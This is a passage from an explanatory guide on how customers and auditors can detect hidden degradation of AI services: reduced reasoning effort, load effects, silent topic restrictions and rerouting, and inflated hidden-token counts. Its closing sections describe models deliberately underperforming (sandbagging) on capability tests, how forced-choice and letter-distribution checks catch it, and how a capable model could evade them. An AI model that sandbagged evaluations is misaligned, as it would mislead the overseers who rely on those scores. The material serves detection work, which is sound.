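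If a model uses fewer tokens and its pass rate stays the same, it has probably become more efficient, and the firm has no reason to complain. Shorter output can also come with better results. On a set of medical tasks for clinicians, GPT-5.6 Sol's visible answers averaged 3,228 characters, compared with 3,818 for GPT-5.5, but Sol scored 60.5 to GPT-5.5's 51.8 after an adjustment for length.

Token counts are also far more sensitive than pass rates. Detecting a fall of 1.7 points, like the one on Agents' Last Exam, would take about 2,700 tasks in each period, even in a paired comparison where a tenth of the tasks change outcome. Now suppose that the number of reasoning tokens on a given task typically varies by about 40 per cent between runs. Working with logarithms, the variance of the difference between two runs is 2 × 0.4² = 0.32, and a 20 per cent cut in reasoning is a fall of 0.223. The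 earlier formula gives

n = 7.85 × 0.32 / 0.223² ≈ 50

Running 50 tasks once in each period gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a cut of a fifth. The results give very little evidence about whether the cut did any harm, so the firm still needs the pass rates.

### Slower service or shallower reasoning

Users often take a slow reply as a sign of a worse service, but delay depends on several things. A simple model is

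delay = w + N/v

where w is the time a request waits before the model starts, N is the total number of tokens, and v is the speed in tokens per second. The table uses invented numbers. Each repair has 600 visible tokens in addition to the reasoning tokens. In September, w is 4 seconds and v is 100 tokens per second.

| Period and setting | Pass rate | Reasoning tokens | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| September, low | 52% | 1,400 | 24 s |
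| September, medium | 65% | 4,400 | 54 s |
| September, high | 80% | 11,400 | 124 s |
| November, high, if the service is slower | 80% | 11,400 | 250 s |
| November, high, if reasoning is shallower | 65% | 4,400 | 54 s |
| November, high, if both have happened | 65% | 4,400 | 110 s |

In the fourth row, the wait has risen to 10 seconds and the speed has halved, but the model does the same work and repairs as many programs. In the fifth, the model reasons as it used to at medium effort, and replies take less than half as long. A customer might welcome the faster replies until the repairs start to fail. The change in the last row is the easiest to miss because the service is slower but the model reasons less, and the two effects nearly cancel out. A customer who measures only response time would find replies slightly faster than in September.

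The firm can estimate the wait, w, and the speed, v, by comparing short repairs with long ones. If a repair with 2,000 tokens in total takes 50 seconds in November and one with 12,000 takes 250, the extra 10,000 tokens take 200 seconds. The speed is therefore 50 tokens per second, which leaves a wait of 10 seconds. With real data, the firm would fit a line through many repairs.

Slow service can still reduce the pass rate if the firm's software stops each task after a fixed time. With a limit of 200 seconds, the typical repair in the fourth row would fail even though the model was reasoning as well as ever. Time limits also complicate published scores. OpenAI ran ExploitGym on an early version of its API that responds faster than the public one, then rescaled the times to public speeds. After rescaling, some runs that had finished within the limit exceeded it. The firm should record timeouts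 separately and rerun those tasks without a limit.

### Testing for load

To find out whether quality depends on how busy the service is, the firm needs to send the same requests at busy and quiet times. It should choose the two windows in advance, because if it compares all 24 hours and picks the worst, it will find a bad hour by chance.

Suppose the firm runs the same 50 programs in both windows on each of 14 days, sending each request at a random minute within the window. Requests in one window aren't independent, because one outage could spoil all 50, so the firm should treat each day as one observation. If the pass rate averages 4 points lower in the busy window and the daily differences have a standard deviation of 6 points, the standard error is 6/√14 = 1.6 points. The gap is then 2.5 standard errors, above the threshold of about 2.2 for 14 days. This is reasonable evidence of a difference,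 though the firm would want another fortnight of data before making an accusation.

The firm's own machines may be busy at the same hours as the provider's, so the firm should save the repairs and run the automatic tests on all of them later, on an idle machine. Repeated prompts can also get faster replies for reasons unrelated to load. OpenAI saves its processing of the start of a prompt and reuses it when the same text arrives again. For GPT-5.6, it keeps this saved work for at least 30 minutes. A short random tag at the very start of each prompt prevents this reuse.

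The firm also compares standard and priority service by sending each request once to each tier, within a few minutes and in random order. If standard requests pass 80 per cent of the time in the quiet window and 72 per cent in the busy one, while priority requests pass 80 per cent in both, the gap between tiers grows from 0 to 8 points, as it would under a load-dependent cut. A gap that stayed the same at all hours would suggest that the tiers differ in some other way. This test needs about twice as many pairs in each window as a simple comparison of tiers, because it subtracts one difference from another.

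Even a clear result wouldn't prove that the provider had chosen to lower quality at busy times. OpenAI routes requests partly by available capacity and chip type, according to its *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026). At busy times, the firm's requests can go to different hardware, which might have a fault that the usual machines don't. If the number of reasoning tokens falls along with the pass rate at those times, reduced effort is the likelier cause.

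### GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026

Users of GPT-5.6 Sol had good reason to be confused in July 2026, because several things changed within weeks. In *The 272K Reality*, Vaughan reports one Codex user's log, in which the average delay rose from 17.95 seconds on 12 July to 59.26 seconds on 19 July. The slowest tenth of requests took over 154 seconds, up from about 33. The "performance index" in the same table, which fell to 30.3 per cent, is 17.95 divided by 59.26, so it measures speed rather than quality.

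In the same period, OpenAI reduced the amount of text the model could work with at once in Codex from 353,400 tokens to 258,400. When a session reaches the limit, Codex condenses the older material, which takes an extra call to the model and can lose detail. Vaughan attributes both the delay and the smaller limit to constraints on OpenAI's infrastructure. His evidence is mostly that they happened at the same time. He also suggests, plausibly, that the general release on 9 July and a reset of usage limits added to the load, but one user's delays can't show that.

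Users reported that an internal effort value for Sol had fallen from 960 to 128. OpenAI said that experiments had temporarily changed the value, and Android Authority reported that the company reversed the change. OpenAI's statement is good evidence that effort changed for some users, since the company had little reason to admit to a change it hadn't made. The two numbers are weaker evidence, because a model asked for a hidden setting may repeat it correctly or make one up. Even if both numbers were right, a fall to 13 per cent of the original value wouldn't mean the model did 13 per cent as much reasoning, because the value may not be proportional to the amount of reasoning.

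In its statement, OpenAI also didn't say how many people the experiments affected, how much worse their results were, or whether the aim was to save computation or to find out how much reasoning users need. It didn't connect the experiments to the slow replies, and lower effort should have made replies faster. A customer with token counts at each effort level from early July could have dated the change and measured its size. If the customer also had pass rates, they could have estimated the harm.

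Users complained about GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 too. OpenAI fixed image understanding in two GPT-6 models that month, but the fix doesn't confirm that anyone had reduced Astra's effort.

### How load changes answers by accident

Load can alter a model's answers even if every setting stays the same, because computers round numbers, and rounding can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. For example, a machine that keeps only three significant digits calculates (1,000 + 4) + 4 as 1,000, because 1,004 rounds to 1,000 both times. But it calculates 1,000 + (4 + 4) as 1,010, because 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

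Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, explains how one customer's answer can depend on other customers' traffic. A server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is. To keep all of a chip's cores working, the software divides up long sums differently for different batch sizes. This changes the order of the additions, which slightly changes the scores of the candidate tokens. When two tokens are nearly tied, that can change which one is chosen.

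Thinking Machines, an AI company, sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open Qwen model 1,000 times at a temperature of zero, which should remove all chance from the choice of tokens. It got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". When the researchers used software that always adds numbers in the same order, all 1,000 responses were the same. This software was slower, though they had not tried hard to optimise it. In a separate test with a smaller model, the best version took 42 seconds to do a job that took the ordinary software 26.

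These differences can affect answers as well as wording. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that batch size and the number and version of the chips can change a model's answers significantly. The problem is worst in reasoning models, where a tiny early difference can lead to a different line of reasoning and sometimes a different final answer. But rounding has no obvious tendency to favour wrong answers. Over many tasks it should mostly add noise, so it is a poor explanation for a lasting fall of 15 points, though it could well explain why one program gets a different repair at noon than at midnight.

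### Anthropic's faults of 2025

Complaints about Claude in August and September 2025 show how a change meant to manage load can lower quality by mistake. Anthropic traced the complaints to three faults. The first sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. The second was a misconfiguration that occasionally made the model produce tokens that didn't belong, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer. The third was a bug in a compiler (a program that translates code for a particular chip) that interfered with the choice of likely tokens.

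*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) reports that the first fault initially affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests, and that a routine change to load balancing later raised the share to 16 per cent at its worst. Suppose a request passes 80 per cent of the time on the right server and 50 per cent on the wrong one. If 0.8 per cent of requests are misrouted, the overall pass rate falls by 0.24 points, which no ordinary customer could detect. If 16 per cent are misrouted, it falls by 4.8 points, which a customer could detect with a few hundred paired runs, but only during the worst hours.

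The faults also affected different models at different times. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public record of the incident, shows that the company was still adding Opus 3 to the list of affected models on 12 September. Ten minutes later, it announced that it had found the causes and put mitigations in place for each. InfoQ (2025) reported that outside observers attributed part of the difficulty to the fact that Claude runs on three kinds of hardware. Two customers who compared notes could easily have concluded that one of them had imagined the problem.

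In the same postmortem, Anthropic denied ever reducing quality because of "demand, time of day, or server load". The denial covers only deliberate choices, so a load-balancing change that accidentally made answers worse doesn't contradict it. It also covers less than some customers may assume, because Anthropic evidently doesn't count a lower default effort as degrading a model. In April 2026, after finding that the lower default in Claude Code had been a mistake, Anthropic repeated that it never intentionally degrades its models, although customers who relied on that default had received worse work.

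The firm can test part of the denial. If pass rates and reasoning tokens stay level across busy and quiet windows for several weeks, any cut in effort under load is either too small for the test to detect or limited to other accounts or tasks. If they vary, the firm has found an effect of load or time, but it still has to determine whether anyone intended it.

### Auditing hidden reasoning tokens

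Much of this depends on the provider's own reasoning-token counts. A dishonest provider could report more tokens than the model produced, or pad the hidden reasoning with filler. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) calls this token inflation. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *CoIn* that hidden tokens often outnumber visible ones by more than ten to one. They cite one benchmark run of OpenAI's o3 that used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772.

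Their own method lets an outside auditor check the count without reading the reasoning. The provider uses a model chosen by the auditor to turn each hidden token, and the block of text around it, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then combines the hashes of these lists into a single hash, much as the attestation system for trusted hardware does with its records, and gives that hash to the auditor. The auditor requests a random sample of the lists and checks that they belong to the set the provider committed to. To catch filler, two small neural networks test whether the sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block fits the final answer.

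The method detected up to 94.7 per cent of inflated counts, but 40.1 per cent when only 10 per cent of the tokens were fake. It also needs the provider to build the set of hashes and answer the auditor's requests. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens* requires less from the provider during an audit. It uses the prompt and the visible answer to estimate how long the reasoning should have been, and flags a reported count that is far from the estimate. But a model can reach the same answer with short or long reasoning, so the audit has to tolerate fairly large differences.

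In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed that a dishonest provider can defeat three published audits, including both of these. They concluded that stronger guarantees need attestation, cryptographic proofs or a rerun by a third party.

These audits also test for inflated token counts, whereas the firm suspects too little reasoning. A provider that cut the reasoning and reported the lower count would pass all of them, and the firm would see the cut in its own records. The firm would be misled only if the provider cut the reasoning but kept reporting the old count.

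Delay offers a rough check on the reported token count. In the invented example, a provider that secretly moved the firm to medium effort but still reported 11,400 reasoning tokens would appear to generate 12,000 tokens in 50 seconds, after the usual 4-second wait. That is 240 tokens per second, up from 100. Legitimate improvements also raise the speed. OpenAI uses a small draft model to propose several tokens at a time for the main model to check, and reported that a better draft model had made token generation over 15 per cent more efficient. A jump of 140 per cent would be harder to explain that way, though new hardware might explain it. The provider could also hide the jump by delaying its replies. Customers on a flat subscription often see no token counts, so they can judge only by the delay and the quality of the answers.

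## Testing for restrictions by topic or user

If most of the firm's 30 lost repairs are in one program that scans server logs for signs of a break-in, the firm should test for a policy restriction next.

### What each kind of restriction leaves to see

A refusal is the easiest restriction to spot. When Anthropic's API blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, it returns a reason and a category, according to the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A firm using the API only has to count the refusals in its own logs.

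In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request goes to an Opus model instead of Fable. The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* adds that the conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. Someone who missed the notice could work with the weaker model for hours and attribute its poorer answers to Fable.

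Unannounced rerouting may still leave traces. The other model's name may appear in the metadata, and the speed, fingerprint or token counts may change.

A silent restriction can also leave the selected model in place and weaken its answers. The model name is then correct, and each answer looks like an honest attempt. A fingerprint taken with harmless questions stays the same, because the restriction isn't active on them. An outsider can observe only that answers on one subject are worse than expected, and measuring that requires some idea of how good they should be.

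### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a restriction of this kind. Fable would keep answering requests aimed at developing frontier language models, but less effectively and without the user knowing. Anthropic's examples of such requests were pipelines for the first stage of training, infrastructure for training across many machines, and the design of AI chips. Flagged requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training another model on Fable's answers) went to Claude Opus 4.8 instead, and Anthropic told the user.

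Anthropic disclosed this in section 1.5 of a 319-page system card, on page 13. Willison (2026) quotes the original wording, which lists three methods. *Prompt modification* changes the text that reaches the model. *Steering vectors* are lists of numbers that the provider adds to the model's internal values as it runs, to shift its behaviour in a chosen direction. *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* trains a small set of weights, which a provider can keep separate and apply only when needed. A modified prompt might change the input token count, but the other two methods would leave no trace in the metadata.

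Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. Goldman's (2026) Fortune article, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that researchers, developers and policy experts objected within hours. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reported that Anthropic announced late the next evening that it would openly reroute these requests to Opus 4.8 as well. Anthropic apologised and rewrote section 1.5 on 11 June.

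The revised card still briefly describes the original safeguard. Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and what Anthropic calls apparent distress in the model. The version Anthropic launched didn't increase the signs of distress. Customers might therefore detect a crude silent restriction through odd behaviour, but they can't count on it.

By the autumn, Anthropic's list of subjects that trigger a visible switch on Fable 5 and 5.1 included a narrow set of frontier development tasks. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) described strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology for Fable 5.2. The company's documented grounds for refusing API requests show that it still restricts frontier development, but by its account users can see the restriction. Customers who want to check that no silent restrictions remain have to test for them.

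### The argument over silence

Anthropic said that keeping the filter silent allowed it to be narrow, which let the company release Fable quickly with very few false positives. If users can see every time a filter is triggered, those who want to get past it can learn its limits, so the provider has to make it broader to keep it effective. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, accepts that this was the company's real reasoning. The drawback of broad, visible filters was also clear that week, when Understanding AI's writer asked Fable "What is protein?" and the question alone triggered a downgrade.

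Later evidence weakens the argument a little. In September, Anthropic named frontier development as one of the three categories in which its filters had the fewest false positives. That filter had been visible since June. Anthropic didn't give a false-positive rate, so the visible filter may still catch far more harmless requests than the silent one did.

Customers objected that they could no longer tell why an answer was bad. Ready (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, writes as someone who runs a small travel site and trained a ranking model for it. If Claude gives him poor advice on that model, he cannot tell whether Claude is confused, his problem has no solution, or a hidden restriction has taken effect. Anthropic uses reports of wrongly flagged requests to improve its filters, but he cannot report a flag he does not know about.

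Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that he could not trust the best model in the world in his own field. If a training method fails when Fable 5 writes the code, the researcher needs to know whether the method or the model's help was to blame. Critics also feared that the restriction would distort benchmarks, and outside evaluators had trouble testing Fable 5.

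Lambert asked why Anthropic hadn't simply added a visible filter, as it had for biology. Mowshowitz also opposed a hidden restriction. He expected many people to suspect sabotage whenever they got a strange answer about machine learning, and thought a visible restriction would do less damage even if it triggered ten times as often. But he pointed out that every AI company trains its models to hold back on some subjects in ways that users can't see. That makes a hidden restriction harder to distinguish from ordinary training than some critics allowed, though a habit fixed in training is easier to measure because it stays the same from one request to the next.

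Other critics objected to the restriction itself, and making it visible doesn't answer them. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was using its top model for frontier research while hindering other people's work, which would increase the imbalance of power. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*, Will Brown of the start-up Prime Intellect told WIRED that Anthropic seemed to trust nobody else to do AI research.

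The critics had the better argument about silence, which Anthropic itself called the wrong trade-off. The estimate of 0.03 per cent may well have been right, but customers could not check it, and those with failing projects had good reason to want to.

### Why random tests miss a narrow restriction

Suppose that a tester sends Fable requests that resemble its general traffic, and that 0.03 per cent of them trigger the restriction. The chance that at least one of n requests triggers it is

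1 − (1 − 0.0003)ⁿ

For this to reach 95 per cent, n must be ln 0.05 / ln 0.9997, or about 10,000. The 0.03 per cent was a share of traffic, unevenly spread, and not a share of developers, as Ready took it to be. If the affected organisations sent average amounts of traffic, at least 30 per cent of their requests would trigger the restriction, while nearly everyone else could send 10,000 requests of their usual kind and never trigger it.

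A restriction is also much easier to detect with tasks chosen to trigger it than from the overall pass rate. If it cuts the pass rate on affected requests from 80 to 40 per cent, the overall pass rate falls by 0.012 percentage points, and detecting that would take about 170 million requests in each period. If every test task triggers the restriction, the fall is 40 points, and about 20 tasks per group are enough. If the filter catches only a quarter of the tasks, the fall is 10 points, and about 290 tasks per group are needed. The tester therefore has to choose the subject in advance, and the provider's published list of restricted subjects is the obvious place to start.

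Anthropic's own results show how much the choice of test matters. Mythos 5 has the same weights as Fable 5 but lacks some of its safeguards. On SWE-bench Pro, which consists of ordinary software problems, Mythos scored 80.3 and Fable 80.0, so someone who ran only this test would have concluded that the safeguards barely affected performance. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which consists of command-line tasks, Mythos scored 88.0 and Fable 84.3, and 20.9 per cent of Fable's attempts triggered a safeguard and fell back to Opus 4.8. If those attempts account for the whole difference, they scored on average about 18 points lower than they would have without the safeguards.

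### Matched tasks

The firm needs pairs of tasks that differ in subject but not in difficulty. It could take a bug from its log-scanning program and put the same bug into a program of similar length that scans logs for slow web pages. Only the first repair is close to a restricted subject. Both tasks should be legitimate work that the firm might need. The firm should not keep rewording a blocked request until the service accepts it, because the aim is to measure how the service treats ordinary work, and because rewording would make the two tasks less alike.

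Even in a carefully matched pair, the two tasks may not be equally hard, since security code can involve unusual libraries. The firm therefore runs the same pairs on a comparison model that has no restriction on the subject, such as an open model on a rented machine. If security repairs are inherently harder, they should be harder for that model too.

Each task needs a new session with no memory of the others. A security file left over from one task could trigger Anthropic's filters on the next. In the apps, the conversation would then stay on Opus, a weaker model, even for later tasks unrelated to security. Users can turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then stops instead of going to Opus, which makes flags easy to count.

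The firm should send all the tasks in random order over the same few days, because restrictions change quickly. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced an update that had cut biology-related switches on Fable 5 by about 85 per cent in its tests, so results from July and September would not be comparable. Flagged tasks can also change how the provider treats later ones. OpenAI may temporarily limit access to its most capable models for cybersecurity work once suspicious activity passes certain thresholds. If scores on both kinds of task drop partway through the test, such a limit may be the cause. OpenAI's safeguards differ between its API and Codex, so the firm should test the product it uses.

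Confidential code is best left out of test prompts, since the provider may store them. The Decoder reports that Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from Fable 5 for up to 30 days, or up to two years if it flags a violation of its policies.

### A worked example

The table gives invented pass rates for 200 pairs of repairs. A verified account is one for which the provider has checked the customer's identity and relaxed some of its safeguards.

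| Who answers | Far from the subject | Near the subject | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service, ordinary account | 80% | 56% | 24 points |
| Service, verified account | 80% | 73% | 7 points |
| Comparison model | 76% | 70% | 6 points |

On the ordinary account, the service does 24 points worse near the restricted subject. The comparison model does 6 points worse, which is an estimate of how much harder those repairs are. Subtracting one gap from the other gives the *difference-in-differences*:

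D = (80 − 56) − (76 − 70) = 18 points

Each of the four pass rates adds some noise. If all the results are independent, the standard error is

√[(0.80 × 0.20 + 0.56 × 0.44 + 0.76 × 0.24 + 0.70 × 0.30) / 200] = 0.063

or 6.3 points. D is therefore 2.8 standard errors from zero, with a 95 per cent interval from about 6 to 30 points. That is good evidence of an effect but a poor measure of its size. Detecting a D of 10 points with 80 per cent power would take about 630 pairs. A paired analysis would usually need fewer.

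The calculation assumes that, without a restriction, changing the subject would lower both models' scores by the same number of points. That is doubtful if one model is much stronger or was trained on much more security code. The firm should choose a comparison model with a similar score on the tasks far from the subject, and preferably use two. It should also run a null test with a subject that no provider restricts, such as software for tracking bird migration. If D is 15 points there as well, the method is measuring some difference between the models that has nothing to do with policy.

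A restriction in the comparison model would also distort the result. If its developer had trained it to avoid security work, its gap would be too wide, and D would understate the effect on the service.

### Comparing accounts

The verified account is a better comparison where the firm can get one, because it can use the same model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that the two have identical weights and that Mythos 5.1 relaxes certain safeguards for vetted customers. Since November, organisations have been able to apply for Mythos 5.2 through separate programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Neither programme is for AI development, so a firm that trains models would have to use other models for comparison.

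In the example, the gap is 24 points on the ordinary account and 7 on the verified one, a difference of 17 points, or about 2.7 standard errors. The verified account's gap is close to the comparison model's, so the security repairs are probably slightly harder. The two accounts score equally on tasks far from the subject, so the verified account is unlikely to simply have a better plan or a higher effort setting. The provider's system seems to treat ordinary accounts differently on this subject. The firm should check that its approval was active on every request.

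The firm can then use the logs to identify the kind of restriction. An effect of 18 points is 36 repairs out of 200. If about that many of the ordinary account's failures came with a refusal or an announced switch to another model, the provider disclosed the restriction, and the firm may only need to apply for verification. If the logs contain no refusals or notices but the metadata list a different model, the provider rerouted requests without announcing it. If every answer came from the named model and the extra failures are simply wrong answers, a silent restriction is a serious possibility, as is a fault in whatever separates the two kinds of account.

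### GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026

A restriction can also affect people it isn't meant for. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026 with what Fortune (2026) described as unusually tight controls, because of the model's potential for hacking. OpenAI said that automated monitoring for suspicious activity might affect legitimate security work, and it invited people who do such work to verify their identity.

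On 12 February, a subscriber posted *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026) on Hacker News. The subscriber had been using GPT-5.3-Codex since the morning, but in the afternoon it became much slower and felt very different. The answering model appeared in Codex's detailed logs as "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11", an older model. The cause was apparently a bug that flagged ordinary users for cyber abuse, and OpenAI seems to have fixed it.

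OpenAI had intended to restrict suspicious users, but it included these users by mistake. Someone who saw from the log that a different model was answering could have wrongly concluded that OpenAI was quietly saving money.

Matched tasks could easily have missed this case. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) recommends a simpler check: have Codex echo the word "test" and read the model name in the output. A request that harmless can reveal rerouting only if the rerouting covers the whole account. The older model would then handle tasks both near the subject and far from it, so both scores would fall and D might stay close to zero. A comparison between accounts would still reveal the problem, because the flagged account would also do worse on tasks far from the subject. OpenAI left the true model name in the metadata, so checking the logs was quicker than either test.

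### Political wording and DeepSeek's code

The subject of a request can also affect the quality of the answer without any restriction. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike tested whether politically sensitive wording changed the code written by DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model. It combined 50 coding tasks with 121 variations of the system prompt, using additions that were irrelevant to the tasks, such as telling the model that it was writing code for a financial institution based in Taiwan. CrowdStrike sent each combination five times, 30,250 requests in total, and had another AI model grade the security of the code.

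When nothing was added to the prompt, 19 per cent of DeepSeek's answers contained vulnerable code. Lawfare gives the figure for a Western open model as 16 per cent. When the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, DeepSeek's rate rose to 27.2 per cent. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50 per cent, but the rise is 8.2 percentage points, or 43 per cent in relative terms.

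That single comparison is weaker than it looks. Each variation produced 250 answers. If the baseline had the same number and all the answers were independent, the standard error of the difference is about 3.8 points, so the rise is 2.2 standard errors. With 120 comparisons against the baseline, about six should pass the usual threshold of 1.96 by chance, and a Bonferroni correction would raise the threshold to about 3.5. The AI grader, which agreed with a human on 91 per cent of 85 answers, adds further uncertainty. If it made more mistakes on code that mentioned Tibet, those mistakes could explain some of the difference. The better evidence is that several related subjects, including the Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong, also led to significantly less secure code.

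If the effect is real, it comes from the model itself, because CrowdStrike ran the published weights directly, without any filter, router or hidden prompt from DeepSeek's own service. But that doesn't mean anyone decided to give Tibetan customers worse code. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code, and suggests, without having tested it, that the effect is a side effect of other training. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training a model to do so may have taught it to associate certain names with bad things. Those associations might then affect its work whenever the names appear. This would be a case of what researchers call *emergent misalignment*, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly in areas the training never covered.

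The refusals in the same study look more like policy. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases, while Western models almost always complied. Before refusing, it often wrote a detailed plan for the task in its visible reasoning, sometimes with pieces of the code, so it could have gone further with the work. Deliberate training also explains refusals on a subject forbidden in the developer's own country more easily than it explains a forgotten password check.

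## Checking errors for signs of deliberate failure

DeepSeek-R1's refusals were easy to see, but a model that hides an ability by answering wrongly is harder to recognise, because each wrong answer looks like an honest mistake. The firm has little reason to suspect this in routine repairs. Auditors who measure dangerous abilities have more reason to, because a low score can lead to fewer restrictions on the model.

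An auditor who sees only the answers can check whether the mistakes fit real ignorance. In *consistency testing*, the auditor tests the same knowledge in several ways, each in a new session. The questions might differ in wording, language, difficulty or format, such as multiple-choice and open. A model that lacks the knowledge should do badly on all of them. If a model gets a multiple-choice question about a network command wrong but uses the command correctly in a script, it has the knowledge, and something else caused the wrong answer.

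Honest models are also inconsistent. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, was inconsistent on 4.3 per cent of Fang and colleagues' factual questions. The auditor therefore needs to measure inconsistency on a control subject, such as geography, where the model gains nothing by failing. Inconsistency on other subjects is worth investigating only if it is well above that level.

An auditor can compare a model's answers to the same question in two languages, as *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) does with questionnaire items in Chinese and English. Suppose a model answers 30 of 200 questions correctly only in Chinese and 10 only in English. The difference is 20/√40 = 3.2 standard errors, which is odd if English is the model's stronger language. But the Chinese translation might give away some answers, or a filter might block more answers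 in English.

### Scores below chance

Psychologists have a similar problem with people who feign memory loss or deafness. One solution is a forced-choice test, where the examinee must pick one of the given answers, guessing when unsure. Someone who doesn't know the answers scores near chance, so a score well below chance suggests that the examinee knows them and is avoiding them. *Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering* (Tsuji, 2023) describes a theft suspect who pretended to have an intellectual disability. Tsuji repeatedly asked him which of two small sets of coins was worth more, and he chose the wrong set more than ten times in a row. Someone guessing would get ten in a row wrong about once in 1,000 attempts.

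The same calculation works for a model. If it guesses on 100 questions with four options each, it should get about 25 right. The probability of getting 12 or fewer right is

P(X ≤ 12) = Σᵢ₌₀¹² C(100, i) × 0.25ⁱ × 0.75¹⁰⁰⁻ⁱ ≈ 0.001

where C(100, i) is the number of ways to choose which i answers are right. An auditor who tests 12 subjects and reports only the lowest score has a 1.2 per cent chance of finding one this low by luck.

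The test detects only heavy avoidance. Suppose that a model knows a share k of the answers, deliberately gets a share s of those wrong, and guesses the rest with a chance c of being right. Its expected score is

k(1 − s) + (1 − k)c

A model that guesses when it doesn't know the answer will be expected to score below chance only if it deliberately gets enough of the answers it knows wrong. With four options, that means more than three-quarters of them, however many it knows. With two options it means more than half, and with ten, more than nine-tenths. A model that knows 80 of 100 answers and deliberately gets half of those wrong would still get about 45 right on a four-option test, compared with 25 expected from guessing alone.

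Many people who feign a disability avoid scoring below chance on forced choice tests. In the studies that Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019) review in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*, these tests detected 40 to 60 per cent of feigners and correctly cleared about 95 per cent of genuine cases. Around 40 per cent of feigners avoided the right answers, and 45 to 50 per cent mixed right and wrong answers to score near chance.

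In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) tried the test on three small models, with 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects. The table shows their average scores; chance is 10 per cent. Each model answered only about a third of the questions under the instruction in the last column.

| Model | Ordinary instructions | Told that this is a high-stakes test | Told to underperform | Told to pick the least likely answer |
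|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 45% | 46% | 43% | 6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 40% | 40% | 26% | 21% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 42% | 41% | 39% | 5% |

No model fell below chance in any subject when told to underperform. Qwen and Phi mostly did not follow that instruction, although they could clearly avoid right answers when told to pick the least likely answer. Llama did get worse, but by choosing the letters E and F far more often, regardless of what the options were.

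No model scored below chance under ordinary instructions or in the high-stakes test either. But the lowest of those 24 scores was 26 per cent, well above chance, so the experiment couldn't show how often an honest model that doesn't know the answers scores below chance.

Honest models can also score below chance. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime", so it would have scored close to zero on Narayanan and Kapoor's 500 composite numbers, where a coin toss would get half right. On 100 four-option questions, where guessing would get about 25 right, a model that always answers A gets 12 if A is the correct answer only 12 times. The expected score is also about 12 if a model guesses but a parser can't read half of its answers and counts them as wrong. *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry*, which proposes this kind of test for hearing loss, lists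 technical and procedural errors among the causes of very low scores. Questions built around popular misconceptions are another cause, because a model that has learned the misconception will choose the wrong answer more often than a guesser would.

The auditor can rule out some of these causes. If the auditor randomizes which letter marks the right answer, the formula holds even for a model with any fixed preference among letters. Reading the raw answers exposes parsing errors. To check for a misconception, the auditor can ask the same question in an open format and see whether the model gives the same wrong answer.

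### Answers that follow a letter

Llama's habit suggests also checking which letters a model chooses, regardless of whether they are right. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Cacioli gave the three models 2,000 questions, once with the options in their original order and once with them rotated. When told to underperform, Llama chose E for 51.2 per cent of the questions in the original order and 49.9 per cent after rotation, although E now stood for a different answer. It was right on 72.1 per cent of questions when the right answer was at E and 4.3 per cent when it was at A. When answering honestly, it scored 38.0 per cent.

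Normalised entropy measures how evenly a model uses the ten answer letters, from 0 if it always uses one to 1 if it uses all ten equally often. Llama's value fell from 0.97 to 0.68 when it was underperforming. Under ordinary instructions, all three models had values of about 0.97 or higher, and rotating the options changed each model's honest score by less than one point.

Some honest models prefer certain letters. Phi chose J for 18.8 per cent of its answers under ordinary instructions in the first experiment. Cacioli accepts that the false-positive rate is unknown, since other stressful prompts might also narrow the choice of letters. Only one small model showed the effect, and a more capable one could choose wrong answers at varied positions.

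### Failing easy questions and passing hard ones

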